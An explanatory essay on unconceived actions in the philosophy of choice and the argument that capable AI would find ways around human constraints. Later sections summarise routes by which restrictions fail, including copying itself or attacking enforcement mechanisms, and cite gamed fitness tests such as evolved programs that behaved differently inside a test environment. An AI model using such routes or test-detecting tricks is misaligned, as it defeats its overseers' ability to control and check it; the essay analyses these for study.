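# Unconceived Actions: Whether Intelligence Includes Knowing What One Can Do

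## What is the argument about unconceived actions?

An unconceived action is something an agent could do but has never thought of doing. An agent, in the sense common in AI research, is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot, a company or a computer program. Philosophers and psychologists study unconceived actions as a limit on human choice. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from this limit that a machine more intelligent than its makers would think of actions they had missed, and that some of these would get around the restrictions they had put on it.

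A woman wants to leave a ground-floor room and finds the door locked. She could climb out through the unlocked window, but this never crosses her mind, so she waits for somebody to come with a key. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar case in *Culture and Value*, in which a man stays in a room with an unlocked door because it opens inwards and he doesn't think to pull it.

### Four reasons for not acting

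Someone standing in the corridor would know only that the woman has not come out. Several quite different explanations fit that fact.

An action is open to an agent if the agent could in fact do it, given its body, its tools and the state of the world, whatever the agent believes. Leaving by the door is not open to her, but climbing out of the window is. She may not climb out because she wrongly believes the window is painted shut, in which case she has thought of climbing out and ruled it out as impossible. She may know that the window opens but decide against it, because the flower bed would ruin her shoes and the caretaker will be back in ten minutes. Or, as in the story, she may never think of the window.

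What would get her out depends on what is keeping her in. If the door is locked, she needs a key. If she wrongly believes the window won't open, she needs evidence that it does, such as seeing someone else open it. If she has considered the window and rejected it, she will change her mind only if the drawbacks of staying or climbing out change, for instance if she smells smoke. But if she hasn't thought of the window, a passer-by could free her just by mentioning it.

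People easily confuse an action that an agent believes impossible with one that never comes to mind, because in both cases the agent chooses among fewer actions than are possible. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract in the philosophy of action, separates them with the example of becoming a doctor. One young person has all the information needed to imagine a medical career, but her self-image makes it seem out of reach for someone like her. Another has never had that information. Neither counts medicine among her options, but the first has judged it infeasible, while the second has made no judgement about it.

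Being unaware of an option also differs from doubting it. If the woman in the room is unsure whether the window opens, she gives it some chance of opening, and she can walk over and try it. But if she hasn't thought of the window as a way out, she isn't asking whether it would work, so she hasn't assigned it any chance, even a low one. Economists and logicians call this unawareness, and they need special models for it because ordinary probability theory describes only an agent's uncertainty about possibilities it is already considering.

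"Never conceived" also covers a range of cases. The woman knows what windows are and has opened hundreds of them. If someone asked her to list the ways out of a room, she would probably name the window within seconds. She lacks only the thought that she might use this one now. At the far end of the range are actions that an agent could not conceive even with help, because it has no concepts in which to describe them. An agent can also see a thing and still not think of using it, as the woman may well be looking out of the window while she waits. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents on everyday digital tasks. In over 90% of attempts, the agents read documentation of a command that would give them the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

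### Actions, strategies and options

An action is a single thing an agent does on purpose, such as turning a handle or moving a chess piece. A strategy is a plan or rule that selects many actions over time. "Try every door, then every window, then shout" is a strategy for getting out of buildings.

The distinction matters because an agent may know every action available to it and still not have thought of the strategy. Games give clear examples, since the rules list the permitted moves and every competent player knows them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, describes how the poker program Libratus surprised expert players by overbetting, or betting more than the pot. It also describes an unusual strategy in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, in which a player abandons the home territory entirely. Poker players already knew that they could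 make a large bet, and Diplomacy players knew that an army could leave home, but these patterns of play were new to them.

The word "option" is harder to define. *Practical Imagination and its Limits* distinguishes between counting as an option any course of action physically open to the agent and counting only those the agent deliberates about, or is at least psychologically capable of deliberating about. The window was one of the woman's options in the first sense. Whether it was one in the second sense depends on whether an option must be something she did think about or only something she could have thought about. Whichever usage is better, the term "option set" can name the smaller collection, the courses of action among which an agent chooses on a given occasion. The woman's option set contains waiting, knocking, shouting and perhaps telephoning a friend.

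An option set can include actions that are not open to the agent. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, give the example of someone who considers going to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. They still count the visit as an option, with zero feasibility, because they define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. This is the reverse of the window case, in which an action was open to the agent but not conceived.

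Option generation is the process by which possible actions come to an agent's mind before it compares them. Kalis and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies of decision-making skip this stage, because the experimenter gives participants a set of buttons or objects to choose from. Someone who has just missed a train has to come up with their own ways to spend the hour. The process need not be deliberate, since an option may simply occur to the agent or be suggested by a film poster. Sometimes the agent has a definite goal and looks for ways to achieve it. At other times, such as on an unexpectedly free day, it has to work out what it wants as well as what it could do. In each case, the agent leaves out nearly everything that is physically possible, such as standing on its head or buying any number of tins of tomatoes.

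Options also differ in how general they are. A family planning a holiday may first choose between camping, a cruise and a cottage, and only then decide where the cottage should be. Someone who doesn't think of a general option also misses the more specific options under it, so a family that never thinks of renting a cottage won't consider renting one in France.

Kalis and colleagues add a distinction between goals, plans and options, which the argument about AI depends on. The thought "start exercising daily" can be any of the three, depending on its role in the person's thinking. If it is a goal, the person wants to bring it about. If it is a plan, the person has some commitment to carrying it out. If it is an option, the person is considering it without wanting it or being committed to it, and may well turn it down.

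### The argument step by step

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to reach goals in many different settings. AI research adopted a similar notion early on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes that notion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve its objectives.

1. An agent cannot choose a course of action that it has not conceived.
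2. Greater intelligence lets an agent conceive more of the courses of action that are open to it.
3. Some of the courses of action that it then conceives defeat constraints whose authors did not foresee them.
4. So a capable AI would find ways around human constraints.

Suppose a jailer locks the door of the room but forgets the window. The woman stays inside because she doesn't think of the window, while a sharper prisoner in the same room climbs out within a minute. The jailer succeeded in confining the woman only because she happened to overlook the same exit he did.

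The four statements are of different kinds, and different sorts of evidence bear on them.

The claim that an agent cannot choose what it has not conceived is a conceptual claim about what choosing is. Kalis and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that a person who does not see an actual possibility as an option will never be able to act on it. The numbered version is a little narrower, since it is about choosing rather than acting. The woman might lean on the window and fall into the garden when it gives way. She would then have left the room by the window without choosing to. One can test such a claim much as one would test a definition, by analysing the concept and looking for counterexamples.

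The claim that greater intelligence lets an agent conceive of more actions is empirical and could have been false. A quick thinker might stop at the first good exit that comes to mind, while a slower one considers a dozen. Testing the claim requires comparing what agents of different ability think of in the same situation. The situation must be the same because the claim is about how many of the actions already open to an agent it thinks of, and a change in the situation can open new ones. A crowbar would let the woman leave by the locked door without making her any more intelligent. Likewise, an AI system can do more with internet access than without it.

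Whether any of the newly conceived actions defeats a constraint depends on what the constraint is, what it leaves open and how much the people who set it know about the place where it applies. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses will not be surprised by a clever move. A chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might play but, as Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability*, can be sure that it will not reach out and upset the board. The game-playing systems in *AI Finds A Way* are therefore good examples of strategies that experts had not foreseen but not of broken constraints, since Libratus beat its opponents within the rules of poker.

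Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explains why examples of the more extreme possibility are hard to find. Conitzer thinks it likely that a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than people across the board, would have options that humans could not have dreamed of, but a human author cannot give an example of such an option. Conitzer therefore imagines ants that have somehow trained humans to serve them. In one story, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ant colonies to spear them. Some ants die in the process. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms in advance because they cannot form the idea of one. This analogy is not evidence about machines, but it shows what it would mean for those who write a constraint to be unable to foresee an action, rather than merely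 failing to foresee it.

The conclusion that a capable AI would find ways around human constraints is a prediction about behaviour, and it does not follow from the three premises. They concern only what an agent can think of and what would work if it acted. "Find ways around" could mean that the AI would think of such ways or that it would use them. To conclude that it would use them, one must also assume that the AI has a goal the constraint obstructs and that nothing else it cares about outweighs that goal. A prisoner who has noticed an unlocked window may stay because she gave her word or because she is waiting for a friend.

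Russell's own account shows why this further premise matters. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against any interference. He also describes a machine that is uncertain what people prefer and has to learn it from their behaviour. Under the assumptions of that model, the machine never does worse, by its own estimate, by letting people switch it off. Both machines could think of the same way to disable the switch, but only the one with the fixed objective would have a reason to use it.

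Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out a related but much more drastic argument, whose conclusion is human extinction. Its premises about goals are that people will specify their values imperfectly and that a badly specified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings. A separate premise is that restrictions will fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. They list four ways this could happen. The agent might take actions that nobody foresaw, work through other people and institutions, build tools or copies of itself, or attack the mechanism that enforces the restriction. An engineer can name the last three in advance, so someone who doubts that AI will take unforeseen actions might still worry that restrictions will fail. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether their conclusion is true.

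### Two separate questions

Discussions of unconceived actions tend to merge two questions. One is whether an agent is limited to the actions it has thought of. The other is whether knowing what one can do is part of intelligence or a separate asset, such as experience or local knowledge.

One can answer yes to the question about confinement and no to the question about intelligence. For example, a brilliant mathematician and the building's caretaker might be in the locked room together. The caretaker thinks of the window at once, having looked after the building for twenty years, but the mathematician doesn't think of it. One might say that the mathematician is trapped but still more intelligent than the caretaker, who is merely better informed.

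One could also give the opposite pair of answers, that intelligence consists in being good at spotting exits and that an agent is not limited to what it has conceived. For example, a simple machine that pushes against each surface in turn until one gives way will leave by the window without having represented it as a way out.

If intelligence by definition includes knowing one's options, the claim that greater intelligence lets an agent conceive of more actions is not purely empirical. The empirical question is then whether the AI systems that people build, and rank by their scores on particular tests, are intelligent in that sense.

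## Is a course of action an option if the agent has never thought of it?

Whether an agent can choose only actions it has thought of depends partly on what counts as an option. Much of the philosophical work on options comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, works through an example that goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A dinner guest can bring only one bottle of wine. She thinks it 60% likely that her hosts will cook chicken, which goes with white, and 40% likely that they will cook beef, which goes with red. The right wine is worth 10 to her and the wrong wine nothing. To find the expected utility of an act, she takes the value of each possible outcome, multiplies it by how likely she thinks that outcome is if she does the act, and adds up the results:

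EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

White comes to 6 and red to 4, so she ought to bring white. Now suppose she could carry two bottles. Bringing one of each would be worth 10 whatever is in the oven. But if bringing both never occurs to her, she does the same sum and again brings white, because the formula ranks only the acts she puts into it.

Counting every proposition as an option doesn't solve the problem. Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that the formula assigns a number to any proposition, including the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition scores very high, but there is no sense in which the guest ought to bring it about. Decision theorists therefore need to narrow the list of options before they rank them.

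### Propositions an agent can make true

Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases. The philosopher David Lewis gave a stricter definition. His options form a partition, meaning they exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities. Each also describes what the agent does in as much detail as he can control. Neither definition mentions what the agent has thought of. On a simple reading of Jeffrey's definition, climbing out of the window is an option for the woman in the locked room, since she would succeed if she wanted to.

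Hedden treats both men as holding that an option is anything the agent is able to bring about. Wolfgang Schwarz objects in a blog post, *What are our options? (again)*, that this misreads Lewis. In one example, Bob is looking at a button that is a light switch, though he isn't sure that it is. He can turn on the light by pressing the button. If that were one of his options, his other options would have to cover the possibility that the button is not a light switch, and Bob can't make that true. So Lewis's definition doesn't count turning on the light this way as an option. But in cases like this, the definition gives the agent no options at all. The most detailed propositions Bob can make true all include the fact that the button is a light switch, so they never cover all the possibilities.

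### Hedden's hiker

Suppose your friend has a headache and you give them pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers but that are actually rat poison. In one sense you ought not to have done it, but in another you did what you ought to have done, given what you believed. Hedden is concerned with this second, subjective "ought". He wants it to guide people, to settle when they deserve praise or criticism, and to predict what rational people will do.

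His main example is a hiker called Jane who comes to a raging creek. She is in fact able to ford it, and that would be best, as she could carry on without a detour. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording it. From cases like hers he draws three requirements:

- **Ability:** something is an option for an agent only if the agent is able to do it.
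- **Belief:** it is an option only if the agent believes that it is able to do it.
- **Same mind:** any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

The expected utility formula gives another reason for the belief requirement. To work out the expected utility of fording the creek, Jane assumes that she fords it, which includes getting across. Her calculation therefore leaves out the chance of being swept away halfway, even though that is what worries her.

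These requirements rule out the obvious definitions. If Jane's options are whatever she is actually able to do, fording the creek is one of them despite her doubts. This definition violates both the belief requirement and the same-mind requirement. Hedden imagines a Twin Jane who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but faces a creek she can't cross. Under this definition, Jane ought to ford the creek and her twin ought to go home, but neither can tell from what she knows which applies to her.

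One might say instead that an agent's options are whatever it believes it can do. But then a hiker who wrongly believes she can cross may be obliged to do the impossible. Or one might say that an agent's options are what it knows it can do. This requires both ability and belief, but two equally confident hikers would have different options if only one of them was right.

Hedden argues that an agent's options at any moment are all the decisions it is able to make at that moment, and only those. Jane and her twin may both be able to decide to ford the creek, whether or not either would reach the other side.

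For this to satisfy the same-mind requirement, the decisions an agent can make must depend only on what is in its mind. Hedden gives the example of the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do anything unless you believe you would fail to do it. A puzzle by Kavka lends this some support. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now that in an hour you will drink something that will make you temporarily ill. You get the money for deciding, even if you never drink it. Since you expect to change your mind before the hour is up, it seems you can't make the decision.

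Unlike Jane, who has thought about the creek, the woman in the locked room has not thought about the window. She has no belief about deciding to climb out, so she doesn't believe that such a decision would fail. She therefore meets Bratman's condition, which oddly makes deciding to climb out one of her options. Hedden also mentions a stricter condition, which requires her to believe that her decision would succeed. Whether she meets it depends on whether her general knowledge of windows amounts to such a belief. Hedden's own account of guidance somewhat favours counting the decision to climb out as an option, since he asks only that people be in a position to know what they ought to do and allows that they may fail to consider the question.

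### Koon's objection

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that no definition of an option can meet both the ability requirement and the same-mind requirement. The argument begins with a kind of case made famous by Harry Frankfurt, in which a hidden demon monitors your brain and will step in only if you are about to make a certain decision. You have lost the ability to make that decision, though nothing in your mind has changed. Hedden replies that a person in this position can't exercise the capacities that rationality presupposes, so there is nothing they rationally ought to do.

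Koon thinks this excuses too much. Suppose you have some savings and could invest them, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect your brain if you are about to choose the woodchipper, but she won't interfere with the other two choices. If you buy the lottery tickets, surely anyone could still criticise you for not investing. Hedden later narrowed his excuse to cases in which the demon blocks the option that looks best. So Koon replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the investment. You would still be badly irrational to pass up the lottery tickets and jump into the woodchipper.

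A more general version of the objection works without a demon. For any person at any moment, there could be somebody in exactly the same state of mind who is about to be killed by a bus they haven't seen. Even a decision takes a little time, so this duplicate can't make one and, by the ability requirement, has no options. By the same-mind requirement, the person who isn't about to die has no options either, and since this applies to everyone at every moment, nobody ever has any options.

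Koon concludes that we should give up the same-mind requirement rather than the ability requirement, because without the ability requirement we would be at fault for not having cured cancer. Hedden could compare only duplicates who will live long enough to decide, but this would concede Koon's point, because whether a bus is coming is not a fact about anyone's mind.

If Koon is right, people may believe in options they don't have and have options they don't know about. Koon proposes that an option is a combination of the smallest movements the agent can consciously control, one for each muscle or mental faculty, during a short interval. At least one such combination would start the woman walking towards the window, regardless of what she thinks about windows.

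Mullen instead gives up the requirement that you be able to make every decision that counts as an option. In ordinary cases, he says, your options are the decisions you are certain you can make, even if you are wrong about some of them. To avoid demanding the impossible, he adds that you ought to do as much of the best option as you can. If you can do no part of it, there is nothing you ought to do.

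He also shows why being physically able to do something is not enough to make it an option. Someone standing in front of a locked safe without knowing the combination is physically able to dial the right numbers, but opening the safe is not an option for them in any useful sense. Unlike the woman in the locked room, who needs only to think of the window, this person has already thought of opening the safe and still doesn't know which numbers to dial.

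### Schwarz's alternative

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes an agent who believes that its options are A and B when they are really A and C. Both B and C are better than A. It seems wrong to say that the agent ought to do C, since it isn't aware of C, but it can't do B.

Schwarz separates the acts an agent can perform, its objective options, from how the agent should represent those acts in its calculations. Suppose you are about to eat a blueberry that, for all you know, could be a poisonous tutsan berry. If you describe the act as "eating a blueberry", you leave out the risk of poisoning. The description must distinguish this act from everything else you could do, which is harder because it must also contain nothing you are unsure of.

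The conflict is sharpest in Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle. In effect he chooses among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. Hedden's decisions, described in ordinary words, are too coarse to distinguish these settings, since "He decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them. "He decides to set his joints in manner V" picks out one setting, but the marksman wouldn't recognise it as his decision. Schwarz imagines offering him a prize for deciding on exactly that setting. If the decision were one of his options under that description, he would be irrational not to win the prize, which is absurd.

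Schwarz suggests that options are labels with no descriptive content. In this model, a robot has a set of motor commands, each with a label in the robot's system of probabilities. The robot might learn that when it picks label X, it moves left 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. If it finds out that the floor is slippery, it can lower that probability. The model treats human choice similarly, except that the labels belong to internal states that direct behaviour rather than to motor commands. Schwarz doesn't intend the model as a description of conscious thought.

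A robot that tries a command for the first time may have little idea what will happen. Whether it has chosen something it never conceived depends on what counts as conceiving. If having a label for an action is enough, then every agent has conceived of everything it can do immediately, and the claim that it can't choose the unconceived is true but barely informative. If conceiving requires some description of the act, the robot is a counterexample. Either way, the woman in the locked room already has a label for each movement that would take her across the room, but she lacks the expectation that those movements would get her out.

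### Why most possibilities never come up

In *Option Ranges*, Chappell argues that the options people consider should not be the same as the options they have, partly because they have far too many to consider. Even a paralysed man who can move one finger a little could spend a month tapping out the *Iliad* in Morse code.

The other reason is that a good person won't even notice some possible actions. Chappell quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams on a man who, while discussing business rivals, says that of course we could have them killed but should rule that out from the start. Williams thinks the idea should never have come up. In *Salience choice vulnerability*, Chappell calls it a myth that the world gives us a small, fixed list of options and that values play no part in what goes on it.

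In *Practical Imagination and its Limits* (2010), Matthew Noah Smith distinguishes what is physically open to people from what they deliberate about or could deliberate about, and tries to explain what limits the options they can consider. People's values and goals rule out some actions, as does the need for their means to fit their ends and for their beliefs to be consistent. Smith argues that these factors can't fully explain the limits. The woman in the locked room wants to get out and knows that windows open, but the window doesn't occur to her.

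He gives the main role to what he calls the practical imagination. He says the norms for constructing a narrative identity, the story through which people understand who they are, are among the most important that govern it. A judge locked in the same room might never picture herself climbing out of the window, while a retired burglar would picture it at once.

This is partly a claim about psychology, and experiments on how options come to mind are relevant to it. It is also partly about criticism. Smith thinks we should examine how someone came to see certain things as options, just as we examine how they reasoned about them afterwards.

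In *Options as mentalia*, Polaris Koi places Smith among those who start with options that exist in the world and ask how the mind narrows them down. Koi instead takes every option to be a mental representation that can guide the agent's conduct, and whose content is a course of behaviour the agent considers feasible for itself. One attraction of this view is that it explains why option sets are finite, since a mind can produce only finitely many representations.

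Koi's main argument is that a painter wondering what to paint is imagining something new, so she isn't choosing from things already in the world. This isn't quite conclusive, because although the picture is new, she could have made the same brushstrokes before she imagined it. Someone who thinks options exist in the world whether or not the agent has thought of them could say that she has only now noticed one.

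The view escapes Koon's argument about duplicates. Koi requires only that the agent consider the action feasible. The person about to be hit by a bus therefore has the same options as anyone else in that state of mind, but won't get to act on them.

But one of Koi's predictions looks too strong. If someone can represent a course of action and it still doesn't become an option, Koi infers that the person has judged it infeasible. That fits the young person who can imagine a medical career but thinks it out of reach, but not the woman in the locked room, who could easily imagine climbing out of the window and hasn't judged it infeasible because it hasn't occurred to her.

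### What this means for the first premise

On Koi's view, it is nearly true by definition that an agent can't choose what it hasn't conceived, because choosing means picking from one's options, and options are things one has represented. This is open to some doubt, because an agent can choose something under an indirect description. For example, the woman might decide to do whatever the next passer-by suggests, and the passer-by might suggest the window.

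If options are in the world, as Koon holds, climbing out of the window was an option all along. The claim is then a psychological one, that agents never deliberately take an option they haven't first represented to themselves. This is plausible for someone weighing up a career, but less obviously true of the marksman. His exact posture is voluntary, according to Schwarz, though he never thinks of it as one posture among thousands.

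Hedden's view falls between these. He takes an agent's options to be the decisions she is able to make, and on Bratman's condition these include some she has never considered. But to make a decision, one presumably has to have in mind what one is deciding to do. So she may have the option of deciding to climb out but be in no position to take it until the thought occurs to her.

Even if a more intelligent agent has more options in Koi's sense, anyone who relies on that definition still has to show that the agent could carry them out. An agent may imagine an escape that would not work, and a constraint fails only if some action would actually get around it.

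### Is it irrational to miss the better course?

The dinner guest thought only of bringing red or white wine, though she could have brought a bottle of each. She chose white, which she valued at 6, when bringing both would have been worth 10.

If options are whatever the guest was able to do, she failed to take the best one. Koon does think options depend on the world, but also thinks it seems unfair to blame people for not taking a course of action they were unaware of, unless their ignorance comes from earlier negligence. Koon therefore follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in separating what people ought to do given their beliefs from what they ought to do given their evidence. The guest was right to bring white given her beliefs, but perhaps she ought to have brought both given her evidence, which includes the fact that she has two hands.

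Hedden directs the criticism at something other than the decision. In his example, a professor is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, but the professor expects to procrastinate and never finish, so the rational decision is to decline. If the professor lacks good evidence for that expectation, the fault lies in the belief. If the expectation is true, the fault is a lack of self-control. If it is false but based on a history of procrastination, Hedden blames the professor's past self. If the evidence was misleading through no fault of the professor's, there is nothing to criticise. The guest differs from the professor in having no mistaken belief about bringing two bottles. If she could not have decided to bring both, any criticism has to be of something earlier than her choice.

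On Koi's view, the agent picked the better of the two options she had, and any failure was in coming up with options before she chose. Smith would let us criticise her imagination for that failure. Williams's example of the man who thinks of killing his rivals shows that failing to think of an option isn't always a fault, since a decent person wouldn't think of that one.

Chappell's argument also counts against treating every missed opportunity as irrational. At any moment there are indefinitely many things a person could do, so no finite person can survey them all and know that one is the best. Chappell directs this against act consequentialism, the view that one should always do whatever has the best consequences, but it also applies to the guest. If overlooking something better made her irrational, almost everyone would be irrational almost all the time.

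It may still be fair to criticise her for not looking for other options. If she spent the whole afternoon worrying about red or white, she had time to ask what else she could bring, and she could have asked that without having thought of a second bottle.

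## Can an agent carry out a strategy it never conceived?

If the woman in the locked room leans on the window and falls into the garden, she gets out without having chosen to. Her escape would be a freak accident, but plenty of behaviour succeeds without anyone planning it to, such as a lucky guess or a spider's web-building. If agents can get around a constraint in this way, we can't rely on it just because they haven't thought of a way around it.

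### One action under many descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man sawing a plank, in a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. These all describe one action, and he may know what he is doing under one description but not under another. Anscombe's test is to ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank. If he replies that he didn't know it was Smith's, he is sawing a plank intentionally but not sawing Smith's plank intentionally.

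The philosopher Donald Davidson held a similar view. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you turn on a light and so alert a burglar. On this view, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, which is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second.

It follows that people can do something on purpose without having thought of it under the description that matters. Suppose the woman sees a kitten caught in the flower bed and climbs out of the window to free it. She realises that she is no longer locked in only when she is standing on the grass. She had thought of climbing out as a way to reach the kitten, but not as a way to escape. One can still say that she couldn't have chosen to *escape* by the window before she thought of it as an escape. But a jailer who was counting on her not to think of it would still have failed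 to keep her in.

The same thing can happen with a pattern of many actions. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man is pumping water into a cistern, and the clicks of the pump happen to beat out a noticeable rhythm. He makes every stroke on purpose, but he doesn't know he is beating out a rhythm. A strategy is also a pattern of many actions, so someone could deliberately take every step of a strategy they had never thought of.

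### Opening a safe without the combination

In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) describes a safe like the one in Mullen's example. Maisy wants to open it but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. Schwarz says that she has the "effective" ability to open the safe, because she could decide to do something that would open it. She lacks the "transparent" ability, which is roughly the ability to open the safe simply by deciding to open it.

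Three facts about the safe can come apart:

- Some sequence of digits opens it.
- Maisy knows that some sequence opens it.
- Maisy knows which sequence opens it.

Maisy knows that the safe has a combination but not what it is. A toddler who thinks the dial is a toy doesn't even know that there is a combination, but might still open the safe while playing with the dial.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2010) asks what we should say if somebody enters a combination at random and the lock happens to open. It sounds odd to say "I opened it, but I wasn't able to open it." Perhaps "able" changes meaning with context or, as a reader of Pruss's post suggests, "can" in such cases means "can intentionally".

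Whichever is right, an agent that chooses to guess can end up carrying out a solution it didn't have in mind, just as it could if it chose to do whatever the next passer-by suggests.

### Knowing that a strategy works and knowing which one

Logicians have built formal models of what agents can achieve when they don't know everything about their situation. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a banker who sets the code for a safe and a robber who doesn't know it. The safe opens if the robber types the right code, but a wrong code closes the vault door and traps him inside.

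In the simplest version, the code is either 0 or 1. One rule always succeeds: if the code is 0, type 0, and if it is 1, type 1. But the robber can't follow this rule, because the vault looks the same to him in both cases. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore count a strategy as executable only if it is uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart:

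if q ~ q′, then s(q) = s(q′)

Here q and q′ are situations, q ~ q′ means the agent can't distinguish them, and s(q) is the action the strategy prescribes in q.

Now suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and goes to lunch. "Type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it would open the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, given here from weakest to strongest:

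1. The agent may happen to behave in a way that succeeds, even if no executable strategy describes that behaviour.
2. The agent has an executable strategy that succeeds, but may not know it.
3. The agent knows that some executable strategy succeeds.
4. The agent knows of a particular strategy that it succeeds.

The robber is at the third level. What separates him from the fourth is the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

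Knowing that some strategy works: ∀q′ ~ q, ∃s such that s succeeds in q′

Knowing which strategy works: ∃s such that ∀q′ ~ q, s succeeds in q′

On the first line, a different strategy may work for each code that the robber can't rule out, while on the second, a single strategy has to work for all of them. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. An older definition of "can", in course notes from the University at Buffalo, requires *de re* knowledge. Under that definition, an agent can bring something about if there is an action that the agent knows will bring it about.

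In *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yuan (2019) apply the distinction to a wartime convoy that has to take one of three routes. Russian mines block route 1, but the British know only that they block one of the three. British intelligence then learns that a German U-boat will take route 2. The mines and the U-boat can block at most two routes, so the British know that at least one is safe, but they can't tell whether it is route 1 or route 3. The Russians know where the mines are, so if the two allies act together, they know which route to take.

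The British and the robber lack information. The woman in the locked room may have all the information she needs but not have thought of climbing out of the window, and these models can't represent that. Suppose she can see that the window is unlatched. Then climbing out would succeed in every situation she can't rule out, so by the *de re* definition she already knows how to escape. Jamroga and Ågotnes assume that agents know which actions are available to them, so their logic describes what an agent's information would support, whether or not the agent has used it.

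### Selection without foresight

A single random guess rarely succeeds, but guessing is far more effective when there are many guesses and something preserves the good ones. In natural selection, organisms vary in ways they can pass on, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Over many generations this can produce an eye or a wing, though nothing in the process conceived of one beforehand.

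*Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from a Victorian critic, who said Darwin's theory implied that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin showed exactly this. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he compares Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's realisation that a machine could calculate without understanding arithmetic, and says both men had discovered "competence without comprehension".

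A pocket calculator doesn't understand long division, but the people who designed it did. Similarly, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that carries out a plan worked out by a firm of consultants. In cases like these, somebody other than the agent conceived the strategy, whereas in natural selection nobody did.

Unplanned selection can also work through people's deliberate choices. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, recounts Darwin's explanation of the fantail, a fancy breed of pigeon. Darwin thought the first person to choose a bird with a slightly larger tail never imagined what its descendants would look like. The early breeders were in the same position as Anscombe's man at the pump. They knew they were breeding from their favourite birds, but not that they were creating the fantail.

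Wasserman argues that violins developed in much the same way. Researchers who measured the sound holes of 470 instruments found that simple round openings had turned into the modern f-shape over several centuries, which made the instruments more powerful. They attributed this to small accidents of craftsmanship, with makers more likely to copy the louder instruments. This is plausible, but gradual change doesn't prove that nobody was planning, because a maker who deliberately tried a slightly longer hole each time would have left a similar record.

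Learning by trial and error does something similar within one lifetime. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in a box that they could open by pressing a bar or sliding a latch, and gave them fish when they got out. The cats generally escaped faster over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that they improved because success automatically strengthened whatever they had done just before it, not because they suddenly saw the solution. He called this principle the law of effect. A cat that first moves the latch while scrabbling at the walls escapes without having conceived of the latch as a way out, though by its fiftieth escape it may well expect the latch to free it.

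Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, uses the same principle. The system tries actions, often partly at random, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The algorithm doesn't need to represent why the behaviour earned the reward. It will strengthen behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring just as readily as behaviour the designers wanted.

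### Surprises in digital evolution

Computer scientists have run into this problem for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about programs that copy candidate solutions with random changes. In many of these experiments, a formula called a fitness function scores the candidates, and higher-scoring ones leave more copies.

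In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground. He scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping for useful limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over. Researchers also used GenProg, a program meant to repair faulty software, on a sorting program, and tested its repairs by checking whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it had no numbers out of order.

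In a 1997 student competition, programs played a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, where they needed five in a row to win. One entrant, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The distant move had come to dominate because it won games, and the network did not need to represent the other computers' memory for this to happen.

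The case closest to evading a constraint comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying computer programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but the copying rates began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it.

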